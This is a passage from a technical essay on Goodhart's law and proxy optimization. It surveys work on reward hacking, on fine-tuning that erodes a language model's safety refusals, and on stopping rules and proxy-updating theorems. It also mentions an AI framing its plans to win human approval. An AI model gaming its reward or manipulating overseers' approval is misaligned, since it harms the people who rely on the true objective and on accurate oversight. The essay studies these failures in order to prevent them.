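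Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that no optimizer is likely to come across, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting a reversal only if the true values of the two policies differ by more than some margin. Small steps help meet this weaker standard, since a small enough neighbourhood contains no two policies that differ by more than the margin. But meeting it only limits the size of the harm and doesn't establish that U rises.

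Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to decide when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that φ is at most 30°. As the path bends along one face after another, the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance. Their rule is to stop when this rate drops below sin φ times the rate in the open interior, which for 30° means half. Below that threshold, the path makes an angle of more than 90° − φ with the proxy's gradient. The true gradient may lie up to φ further from the path, so U could be falling.

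In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in the true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true objective that the angle permits. The rule needs a reliable upper bound on φ, which is itself information about U. If the real angle is larger than the designer thinks, the guarantee no longer holds.

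### Baker's measure of distortion

Economists studying bonuses arrived at the same angle. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterizes a performance measure by its distortion and risk. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, describes Baker's geometric measure of how well a performance measure fits the employer's goal. It compares two vectors. One gives the amount an extra unit of effort on each task adds to the true payoff, and the other gives the amount it adds to the measured result. The degree of fit is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. They are the gradients of U and P, so the angle is φ.

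Gibbons works through a version with two tasks. The true payoff rises at the rates f = (f₁, f₂) and the measured result at the rates g = (g₁, g₂). Effort costs the worker half the square of the amount spent on each task. The best bonus per unit of the measured result is then

b = (|f| / |g|)·cos φ

The fraction corrects for scale by making the bonus smaller when the measure is easy to push up. The cosine reduces the bonus when the measure points in a different direction from the tasks' true value. If both tasks are worth 1 but the measure counts only the first, then f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0), the angle is 45° and b is 1. The worker puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. The payoff minus the cost of effort is ½, compared with 1 if the employer could reward both tasks. In this model the best bonus always yields a share cos²φ of the attainable net payoff, which is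 a quarter at 60°.

These models describe neglect of an omitted term better than damage to it. Thiele assumes that effort on a task never lowers the true payoff or the measured result, which keeps the angle between 0° and 90°. In Gibbons's cost formula, effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, and he notes that this excludes the potentially important case where tasks compete for the worker's attention. The nail factory's angle of 108° is possible only because shrinking the mould destroys some existing value.

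Gibbons also reports Baker's point that a measure can be highly correlated with the true payoff and still create bad incentives. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price both move with the business cycle, so they may rise and fall together for years. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, and a manager whose pay depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run. A measure is good if the actions it encourages are valuable. People often trust a proxy because it has tracked the true objective in the past, but that record may reveal little about φ.

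### When the omitted term has no slope at the start

If W has zero slope at the start, or a slope at right angles to the proxy's, the first-order change in W is zero and only the remainder is left. In this case a shorter first step reduces the loss of W per unit of proxy gain. In systems with very many parameters, unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.001 with a million parameters.

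Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study an example from language models. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrower task, such as solving maths problems. This can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. Here, performance on the new task is the proxy and safety is the omitted term.

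Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at an optimum for safety, so the slope of W is zero there. They also assume that safety is sensitive to only a few directions among the model's parameters, and that the first update avoids them. Safety would barely change if later updates also avoided those directions, but they argue that the curvature of the new task's objective bends the path of fine-tuning towards them.

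A toy example with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let P = x + xy and W = −y²/2, and start from (0, 0). The gradient of P there is (1, 0), so the first step changes only x and does not affect W. Once x is positive, raising y also raises P, so the path begins to curve. After a short time t of climbing, x is about t, y is about t²/2, and W has fallen by about t⁴/8, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by about 16.

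Springer and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Under their conditions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. An early check would find almost no harm and would be a poor guide to later harm.

In the toy example, many short steps are worse for W than one long step. A single step equal to the full gradient at the start ends at (1, 0), where W is unchanged. A hundred steps, each a hundredth of the current gradient, end near (1.17, 0.54), where W has fallen by about 0.14. The short steps follow the curve more closely, so they raise P further but also lower W.

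Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a perfect start is an idealization, but say that weaker conditions are enough for their main results. They call the loss of safety inevitable, but it follows only if the new task's curvature pushes towards the sensitive directions. Fourth-power growth is also slow at first. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that models lose their safety training after only a handful of fine-tuning steps on harmless data, which would require either strong curvature or steps that are not very short.

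The same paper tests the first-order explanation, which is that the damage comes from a small number of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Random examples and those at the top and bottom of the gradient ranking all damaged safety to a comparable degree, whereas the explanation predicts that choosing examples by their gradients should make a large difference. The paper concludes that conflicting gradients are enough to cause the damage but not necessary for it. A designer who had checked the angle at the start and found no conflict would still have lost much of the model's safety training.

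## How the proxy's error grows with distance

In the fine-tuning example, the first update barely affected safety, and the harm came later, as training moved the model further from its starting point. This is the pattern of extremal Goodhart, and many proxies outside machine learning fail the same way.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe extremal Goodhart as one of four types of Goodhart effect, expanding an earlier taxonomy by Garrabrant. The other three are regressional Goodhart, where selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them; causal Goodhart, where acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal; and adversarial Goodhart, where somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. Regressional errors often only make results worse than the scores suggest, but they can do more harm if very large errors are common enough,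 as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows.

Manheim and Garrabrant picture an optimizer as a regulator who permits only states in which the proxy exceeds a set threshold. Suppose a department hires only people who publish at least a certain number of papers a year. Among candidates with two to eight papers, those with more may well be the better scientists. If the department raises the threshold to fifty, most who qualify may be laboratory heads who put their names on everything their groups produce. The department is now choosing from a different group of people, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

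### Two ways for the relationship to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "model insufficiency" for cases where the true relationship is the same everywhere but people have learned a version that is too simple. Their formula builds the proxy from the goal's value and slope at an observed state, much like the linear model in a trust-region method. In their example, a machine-learning system fits a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data, and optimization then moves to a region where those terms matter.

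The department in the earlier example shows how quickly this can happen. Its research success was 94.5 points at nine papers a year, 100 at ten and 104.5 at eleven. Someone with only these figures might conclude that each extra paper adds 5 points, which fits all three to within half a point. At twenty papers, the same rule predicts 150 points, but the actual figure is 100.

The other form is a change in regime, where the proxy and the goal are related differently in different regions. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so its readings no longer match storm damage above that speed. The relationship can also change in the world itself. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

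Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for this case adds one constant to the proxy below a cutoff and a different constant above it. Suppose the goal equals the proxy up to 50 and the proxy minus 20 beyond that. A step from 49 to 50 raises the goal by one point, but a step from 50 to 50.01 lowers it by almost 20. Past the cutoff, raising the proxy raises the goal again, so someone who studied only the trend on either side would find nothing wrong. Short steps don't prevent such a drop, but someone who measures the goal after each step will notice it soon after it happens.

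### A bound with two parts

When the relationship changes smoothly, calculus gives a limit on the error. Let e be the largest possible difference between the slopes of P and U at the centre, and let L be the most by which this difference can change per unit of distance. At distance t from the centre, the slopes then differ by at most e + Lt. Adding this up over a step of length Δ gives

error in the predicted change of U ≤ e·Δ + L·Δ²/2

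The department's rule of 5 points per paper has the right slope at ten papers, so e is 0. With L equal to 1, the bound says the error is at most 0.5 for one extra paper and 50 for ten, and in this case the errors are exactly that large.

With e = 0.1 and L = 0.02, both parts contribute:

| Distance Δ | e·Δ | L·Δ²/2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
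| 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The e·Δ part is present from the first step because it comes from omitted terms that already have a slope at the centre, such as nail size in the factory example. The L·Δ²/2 part starts out negligible and overtakes the e·Δ part at a distance of 2e/L, which is 10 in this case. This second part describes the smooth form of extremal Goodhart. At a sudden change of regime there is no finite L, so the bound doesn't apply.

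If the proxy gains 0.5 points per unit of distance, the same numbers give a safe radius of 20. At distance t, U gains at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.02t points per unit. This is positive up to a distance of 20, so each step in the same direction raises U until then. Beyond 20, U may start to fall, and beyond 40 it may be lower than at the start. Claim B holds within the safe radius, and the bound also gives the advance limit on harm that claim C requires. If e were 0.5 or more, the bound would not guarantee any safe radius.

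### Why nearby data are not enough

Using this bound requires knowing L, which is hard to estimate from measurements near the centre. At a distance of 1, an L of 0.02 changes U by only 0.01. If each measurement of U has a typical error of 0.05, averaging about a hundred measurements reduces the error to half the size of the effect. At a distance of 0.5, the effect is a quarter as large, and the same relative precision takes about 1,600 measurements. Yet at a distance of 30, the same curvature could lower U by 9 points.

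Even perfect measurements near the starting point are not enough to determine how large the proxy's error becomes farther away. Suppose the proxy omits a term that is zero up to a distance of 1 and equals −k(x − 1)² beyond it, where x is the distance. The term has no jumps or corners, and measurements within a distance of 1 are the same whether k is zero or a million, but at a distance of 10 the term equals −81k. Someone with only nearby data can rule out a large k only by making an assumption, which may be sensible but doesn't come from the data. Nor can they locate a regime change if all their data come from one side of it.

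A good track record supports a proxy only under the conditions that produced it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about correlations, treating them as limited evidence of association. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide. The paper adds that stronger optimization does not always make outcomes worse, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

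Control engineers face a practical version of the problem when they tune a running machine, because a bad setting can break it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider it clear that no algorithm can stay within safe settings without additional assumptions. The popular SafeOpt algorithms start from settings already known to be safe and extend the safe region step by step, using assumptions about how smooth the performance function is.

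Suppose a known setting scores 5, any score below 3 is dangerous, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Every setting within 4 units must be safe. If engineers try a setting 4 units away and it scores 4.5, every setting within 3 units of that one is also safe. But if the score can change by 1 per unit, the first trial could have scored as low as 1.

SafeOpt's guarantees therefore depend on the assumed limit, and also on an upper bound on a norm, a number that summarizes how irregular the performance function is over its whole range. Fiedler and colleagues know of no current way to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, and in their simulations invalid bounds led to significant safety violations. They prefer an algorithm that needs only limits on the slope and the measurement noise. Engineers can sometimes obtain a slope limit from the physics of the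 machine or a detailed simulation.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. Its algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and chooses a bound higher than most of their norms. The guarantee assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as those of the random functions. This is more flexible than a fixed guess, but it is still an assumption about behaviour that nobody has observed. The search can run unsafe trials if the estimate is too low, or stop early if it is far too high.

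All of these methods measure actual performance, U, rather than the proxy, P, at every trial. A department that can only count papers can't use them to find out how far it can safely push the count.

Theory sometimes shows that a safe amount of optimization exists. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under the paper's conditions, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, however little information the designer can convey about the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. This supports the intuition behind small steps, but a designer would still have to find the right proxy and the right constraint to act on it.

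### Armstrong's surgeon

The bound also assumes that people know how to measure distance. Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, gives an example where measuring distance is the main difficulty. An AI system is meant to cure cancer. Its training data show surgeons cutting out tumours, with each operation scored by how few cancerous cells remained. The system can cut out tumours with a scalpel, cut them out more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

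Acid destroys cancer cells, so it scores very well on a proxy that measures how few remain. The proxy omits the patient's survival, but the training data showed no conflict between the two because patients with fewer remaining cancer cells tended to live longer. Using a scalpel is safe because the surgeons in the data did the same, but a system that only imitates them cannot do much better than they did. Laser and acid both lie outside the data, so if distance depends on the tool, a limit strict enough to exclude acid may well exclude the laser too.

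Armstrong proposes comparing outcomes instead. In follow-up data, patients with good scores might be more likely to survive the operation, live for some years, thank the surgeon, pay more tax and eventually develop dementia (the last two because they live longer). A system that raises the score while keeping these features at their usual frequencies will choose the laser over the acid, because laser surgery has similar results to ordinary surgery, while acid dissolves the patient and so produces none of these outcomes.

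This works better than a limit on the choice of tool, but it preserves bad features along with good ones. Armstrong points out that the system would cause some unnecessary pain, avoid reducing the risk of dementia, and nag its patients to thank it and file their tax returns. The data don't separate features that people value from features that accompany them. He proposes asking people which features matter and starting with small changes, then increasing them gradually as people respond. He also warns that a capable system may present its plans in ways that make people more likely to approve, so their answers are noisy and biased evidence about U.

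### When the optimizer reaches a boundary

Optimizing P can become harmful far from the starting point even if the slopes of P and U never change. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, both rewards are linear functions of the occupancy measure, so L is zero everywhere. Harm can still begin when the optimizer reaches a face of the solid that contains all possible policies and has to change direction.

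The smallest useful example has one state and three actions. A researcher writes up each finished project as one full paper, splits it into two thin ones or leaves it unpublished. The proxy counts papers, so the three actions score 1, 2 and 0. Suppose that their true values are 3, 2 and 0, and that the researcher begins by choosing each action a third of the time. The steepest path for the proxy goes through these points:

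| Point on the path | Full paper | Two thin papers | Unpublished | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Boundary | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At first the researcher turns unpublished projects into thin papers, which is good for both objectives. Once the unpublished projects run out, the only way to publish more is to split full papers. The omitted term W is worth 2 points for every full paper, so it stays constant up to this boundary, where claim A holds perfectly, and then falls to zero as full papers are split. A graph of U against P would rise with a slope of 1 and then fall with a slope of −1. This looks like a change in regime, although the value of each action stays the same throughout.

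U can start to fall at a face only if φ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that face. In the example, these angles are about 49° and exactly 30°, and U falls. A proxy within 30° of the true reward could not have made U fall at this face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle to the perpendicular keeps shrinking along a steepest path, so U can start to fall at later turns even when the proxy is fairly accurate.

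Their experiments covered grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, cliffs where the agent may slip, randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and trees up to nine levels deep. They trained each policy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, from low levels where the agent acts almost at random to high levels where it follows the proxy almost perfectly. Each run used ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and the experiments produced 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell about equally often under two definitions of pressure.

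In a separate analysis, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops (correlation about 0.29) and earlier peaks (correlation about −0.34). Both results fit the geometric account, but the correlations are too weak for the angle alone to be a good guide to when a particular proxy will fail. The number of states had no detectable effect on the size of the drop. This is a reason not to expect the problem to vanish in larger environments, though even the largest environments tested were tiny compared with anything a language model deals with.

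### What it takes to stop in time

The stopping rule compares the proxy's gain per unit of distance with its value in the interior. In the researcher's case, this rate halves at the boundary. A designer who knows that φ is at most 50° stops when the rate drops below sin 50°, or 77%, of its original value, and so stops exactly at the boundary, where U is highest. A designer who wrongly believes that φ is at most 25° stops only if the rate drops below 42%, so they carry on to the end and lose a seventh of the true reward.

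Now suppose that a pair of thin papers is worth 4 points instead of 2. The proxy and its path are the same as before, but U rises all the way, from 3.67 at the boundary to 4 at the end. The designer with the 50° limit still stops at the boundary, because nothing in the proxy distinguishes this case from the harmful one. In the experiments, the size of the sacrifice varied a great deal between environments:

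| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliffs | 44% | 42–44% |

In some runs the loss was negative, meaning the agent ended up with more true reward than if it had continued. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than the final score. They prove that if an optimizer's gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, no other stopping point on its path has a better worst case.

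Karwowski and colleagues suggest finding an upper limit on φ by estimating it from the method and amount of data behind the proxy, or by measuring the angle directly with an expensive source such as expert judgement. But the angle depends on every state and action an agent could reach, including those the base policy rarely visits. Two rewards can agree on nearly everything the base policy does and still be separated by a large angle. A large amount of data about ordinary behaviour may therefore be little help in estimating φ, for the same reason it is little help with L.

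A designer can also use the limit on φ to change the training objective. Karwowski and colleagues derive a penalty that makes a policy maximize its reward under the worst true objective within the permitted angle, so the designer is not restricted to points on one path. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward. Its algorithm must estimate occupancy ratios with a second network, and its convergence guarantee depends on the error in that estimate.

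Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a version of the rule that gathers information about U during optimization. When the original rule would stop the optimizer, this version queries a source for a better proxy and a smaller limit on the angle, and then continues. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided every limit is correct and the limits eventually shrink to zero. It could need far fewer queries than a method that measures U after every step, because it queries the source only when some possible true reward within the permitted angle might be about to fall.

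## A theorem on incomplete objectives that are updated often

Karwowski and colleagues' method calls for a better proxy when the true objective might be about to fall. A human could also replace the proxy at regular intervals. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares this approach with never changing the proxy. In the paper's model, optimizing a fixed proxy can do unlimited damage, while replacing it frequently guarantees an improvement. The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the optimizer and what the human knows.

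### A world of attributes and limited resources

The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes, each of which measures something a human cares about. The true objective U and a cost function C both rise with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

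The human gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, a proxy P that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The robot changes the state continuously and eventually raises the proxy as far as resources allow. The human knows nothing else about the path the robot will take.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a platform that recommends content. U is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

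Suppose that revenue starts at 2, engagement quality at 4, diversity at 6 and well-being at 6.63. The squares add up to 100, so nothing is left over, and U is 18.63. U is highest, at 20, when every attribute is 5. Squares make sense as a cost only for positive amounts, so assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

### What happens if nobody replaces the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the state converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher. The platform ends with 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality, no diversity and no well-being. The proxy has risen from 6 to 14.14, and U has fallen from 18.63 to 14.14.

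This is a precise version of Russell's remark about extreme values, with the limited resource made explicit. It doesn't show that the end state is bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and have a U of at least u must be compact for every level u, however low. Compact here means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction then either runs out of resources or drives U below u.

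If the condition holds for every u, then any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings U down to u or lower, provided that the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, the guarantee fails for some proxy and some path.

A two-attribute example from Neth illustrates this. The recommender can't, because with floors at zero its U never ends up below 10. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, U is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The robot starts at (3, 3), where U is 6. If beauty has a floor of 0, the robot finishes with x and U both at about 4.25. With a floor of −10, U ends at about −5.7, and with a floor of −100, at about −95.7. Lowering the floor barely raises the proxy, since x can never exceed 4.322.

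The proof of the damaging half of Theorem 2 follows the same logic. Among all feasible states where U is at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor permits, the robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute further. U must then be below u, since no state with a U of u or more scores that high. In the example, every state with a U of at least 0 has an x of at most 4.318. The states with a U below 0 all lie in the last 0.004 points of the proxy.

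Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe situations where the compactness condition holds. Roughly, it holds if each attribute contributes separately to U and to the cost, the cost always rises at some minimum rate, and the value added per unit of resources falls toward zero as an attribute increases. This assumption is familiar in economics and describes cases where trading one attribute for another is worthwhile at first but later stops being so.

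### Sensitivity

The local result depends on how much each attribute is worth for the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this its sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the gain in U from a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the cost of that increase. On the platform, every attribute adds 1 to U per unit, and the cost of another unit is twice the current amount, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). This is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement quality, 0.083 for diversity and 0.075 for well-being. The scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity because increasing it has the lowest cost.

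If the robot lowers well-being by 0.1, it frees about 1.3 of the 100 units of resource. That is enough to raise revenue from 2 to about 2.31, so U rises by about 0.21. If it instead lowers revenue by 0.1, it frees only 0.39 units, which add 0.03 to well-being, and U falls by about 0.07.

Shorter steps do not reverse either sign. With changes of 0.01 instead of 0.1, U rises by 0.023 in one direction and falls by 0.007 in the other. To first order, the change in U is the amount of resource moved times the difference between the two sensitivities. A designer whose proxy counted well-being and omitted revenue could therefore lower U with steps of any size.

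### The efficient robot and the local guarantee

Even with the right attributes in the proxy, a robot could lower U by destroying something for no reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the robot is efficient. A state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. An efficient platform, for example, would sacrifice diversity only if it gained something in return, such as revenue.

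In Theorem 3, the human builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state. Every included attribute must have a clearly higher sensitivity than any omitted one. For the omitted attributes, the proxy treats their current levels as constants. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficiently reachable state that improves this proxy also has a higher U. The theorem assumes that U and C are smooth, that U has diminishing returns (is concave) and that C has increasing costs (is convex).

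The argument has three parts. An efficient robot never raises an omitted attribute, because putting it back where it was costs less and doesn't affect the proxy. It also doesn't leave resources idle after taking them from an omitted attribute, because it could then have taken less. So whatever the omitted attributes give up goes to attributes in the proxy, which produce more U per unit of resource. If r is the resource that the proxy attributes gain and d is the largest change in any one attribute, then

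gain in U ≥ γr − Kd²

where γ is a positive number that depends on the gap in sensitivity and K is a constant that depends on how sharply U and C curve. Over a short enough step, the γr part outweighs the Kd² part.

On the platform, revenue and engagement quality have the two highest sensitivities at the start, so the designers happened to choose the right proxy for that moment. In the table, a robot moves resources only from well-being to revenue, while engagement quality stays at 4 and diversity at 6. Every state in the table is efficiently reachable from the start.

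| Well-being | Revenue | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.63 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 18.63 |
| 6.00 | 3.46 | 7.46 | 19.46 |
| 5.00 | 4.80 | 8.80 | 19.80 |
| 4.00 | 5.66 | 9.66 | 19.66 |
| 3.00 | 6.24 | 10.24 | 19.24 |
| 2.00 | 6.63 | 10.63 | 18.63 |
| 0.00 | 6.93 | 10.93 | 16.93 |

U peaks when revenue and well-being are equal, at about 4.9 each, and returns to its starting value when the two have swapped values. The theorem defines improvement relative to the starting state, so a well-being of 3 on this path would still count as an improvement, although U has been falling since its peak. The size of the safe neighbourhood also depends on the path. If the robot instead trades diversity for engagement quality, the whole gain is gone when diversity has dropped from 6 to 4.

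### Replacing the proxy before it fails

Proposition 4 turns the local result into a procedure. At regular intervals, the human identifies the attributes that are most sensitive in the current state and gives the robot a new proxy over them. If the robot never moves faster than v and updates are τ apart, it can travel at most vτ between updates. As long as a ball of that radius fits inside the safe neighbourhood, every interval ends with a higher U than it began with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react. A faster robot therefore needs more frequent updates.

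The procedure can continue until no group of attributes is clearly the most sensitive. If the proxy can include two attributes, that happens when the top three are tied. For instance, the platform might reach 4.5 each of revenue, engagement quality and diversity, with 6.26 of well-being. U is then 19.76, which is better than at the start but still below 20, and the guarantee no longer applies.

This resembles a trust-region method more closely than small steps on a fixed proxy do, because it limits distance and uses a new model at each new centre. But the model doesn't agree with U to first order. The proxy has the right slope for the attributes it includes and a slope of zero for those it omits, while on the platform the true slope for each omitted attribute is 1. Such an error can make a trust-region step fail at every radius. Theorem 3 avoids these failures because the efficiency assumption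 and the ranking by sensitivity restrict the directions the robot can take. No ratio test is necessary because the human compares sensitivities before the step, but the procedure can't detect a mistake in that comparison.

### What the theorem leaves unprotected

Theorem 3 supports claim B, that a step which raises the proxy also raises U, but not claim A, that the omitted terms barely change. In the proof, omitted attributes either fall or stay level, and their losses help make the improvement possible.

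When well-being falls by 0.1 and revenue rises by 0.31, the loss in the omitted attributes is about a third of the proxy's gain. With a step a tenth as long, the loss is about 30% of the gain, and even shorter steps barely change that proportion. By the time three attributes are tied at 4.5, diversity has fallen by a quarter from its original level, although U could have risen in every interval up to then.

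Claim A does hold while some resources are unused. An efficient robot leaves the omitted attributes alone until it has used up those resources, because lowering an attribute before then would be an unnecessary change. Systems that start at or near a Pareto optimum have no such reserve.

An omitted attribute gets some protection later, because its sensitivity rises as it becomes scarce, and eventually it should be among the most sensitive attributes and enter the proxy. But the robot stops taking from it only because the human has noticed the scarcity and changed the objective. On the path in the table, well-being becomes one of the two most sensitive attributes only after it has lost about a quarter of its original level, when it drops below about 4.9 and becomes scarcer than revenue.

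### Weaker and stronger assumptions

The local guarantee does not hold without efficiency. Proposition 3 covers the worst case when the human knows only that the proxy will rise. The robot might raise a proxy attribute at a rate of 0.01 and lower an omitted one at a rate of 100. This counts as successful optimization because the proxy improves, but U falls from the start. The best worst-case strategy is to switch the robot off at once, which leaves U unchanged.

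A speed limit would make this result less severe but wouldn't change the advice. On the platform, a robot that can move at most 0.1 between updates can lower U by at most 0.2, whichever direction it takes. The human then knows in advance the most harm the robot can do between updates, as claim C requires, but still has no assurance that U will rise.

Real optimizers are probably not efficient in this sense. The proxy doesn't penalize a robot for waste in attributes that the proxy omits. If a recommender finds two equally profitable ways of ranking videos, and one is worse for users, its objective doesn't favor either. The efficiency assumption excludes this kind of careless damage, which is a large part of what people fear from incomplete objectives.

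Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Their Proposition 2 states that if the proxy is U with the omitted levels filled in as constants, it equals the true objective in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. On the platform, such a robot would bring revenue and engagement quality to 3.16 each, raising U from 18.63 to 18.96. Claim A holds here because the robot's instructions require it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and that existing methods try to do so by limiting changes to the world as a whole.

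Neither remedy alone reaches the best possible state, but Proposition 5 shows that a combination does. At each update the human picks a proxy over the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. Resources then always flow from where they do the least good to where they do the most. If the robot finishes each exchange before the next update, the platform needs only four:

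| Attributes in the proxy | Result | U |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and well-being | both 4.90 | 19.798 |
| Engagement quality and diversity | both 5.10 | 19.996 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | both 5 | 19.998 |
| Diversity and well-being | both 5 | 20 |

Each proxy omits two of the four attributes, yet the sequence ends at the optimum. Every attribute appears in the proxy at some point, including well-being, which the designers had left out because they could hardly measure it.

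### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth accepts the model as a useful account of proxies that leave things out but thinks the compactness condition fails to explain when such proxies do harm. The condition is too weak in one way, because it can hold when optimizing the proxy does no harm. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, so that U is 4, and beauty has a floor of 0. Compactness holds, but optimizing happiness alone raises U to about 4.25. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and a floor of 0 is too high in this example.

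In another way, compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a lower limit. If U never falls below some level, then for a low enough u the set includes every feasible state and stretches to infinity. Neth takes the happiness and beauty example and squeezes U into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Starting from (3, 3), optimizing the proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness now fails. The condition therefore doesn't seem to capture what goes wrong, since it depends on whether U has a lower limit.

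He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every state that maximizes U has some omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, if the robot converges to a state, all omitted attributes are at their floors there, so that state cannot maximize U. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy to convergence then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

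The recommender satisfies both conditions when it begins from the starting state used above. The best state has 5 of everything, so Minimal Balance holds. Without any well-being, the highest possible U is 17.32, reached when the other three attributes are each 5.77. This is below the starting value of 18.63, so Actual Balance also holds, and U ends lower than it began.

If the platform starts with 9.85 of well-being and 1 of everything else, U is 12.85, Actual Balance fails, and optimizing revenue and engagement quality raises U to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that optimizing any pair of attributes eventually leads to a loss in their simulation of this example, but this gain shows that the result depends on where the platform starts.

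Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. With revenue at 1, engagement quality at 2, diversity at 3 and well-being at 9.27, U starts at 15.27. A platform with no well-being could reach a higher U, so Actual Balance fails. Optimizing the actual proxy still lowers U to 14.14.

Neth's conditions are easier to accept than compactness because they require less information about U. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better or worse than others. He supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that existing arrangements often exist for a reason even when nobody can measure what they protect. That is plausible for a university department with decent research but might be false for a badly run one.

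Neither condition helps with small steps, because both describe only where optimization ends. U can fall from the first step even when Actual Balance holds. Neth says that results about the short run would need more restrictive assumptions about the path. Theorem 3 makes such assumptions, so it remains the more relevant result here.

### Does updating require measuring U?

Neth's main objection to changing the proxy, which he directs at Proposition 5, is that it requires the information whose absence made a proxy necessary. He argues that the designer must be able to measure every attribute, since different ones enter the proxy at different times, and must measure U itself to work out their sensitivities. The robot must also hold constant the attributes left out of the current proxy, although people may have no way to tell whether those are changing.

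Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a partial answer. In their model, the human sees the full state at every update, but the robot's objective can include only a limited number of attributes. It therefore makes sense for someone who knows all the attributes to still use a proxy, just as a manager might understand a department well without being able to write that understanding into a formula. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example fits Neth's reading better, since the designers in it choose attributes by how easily they can measure them.

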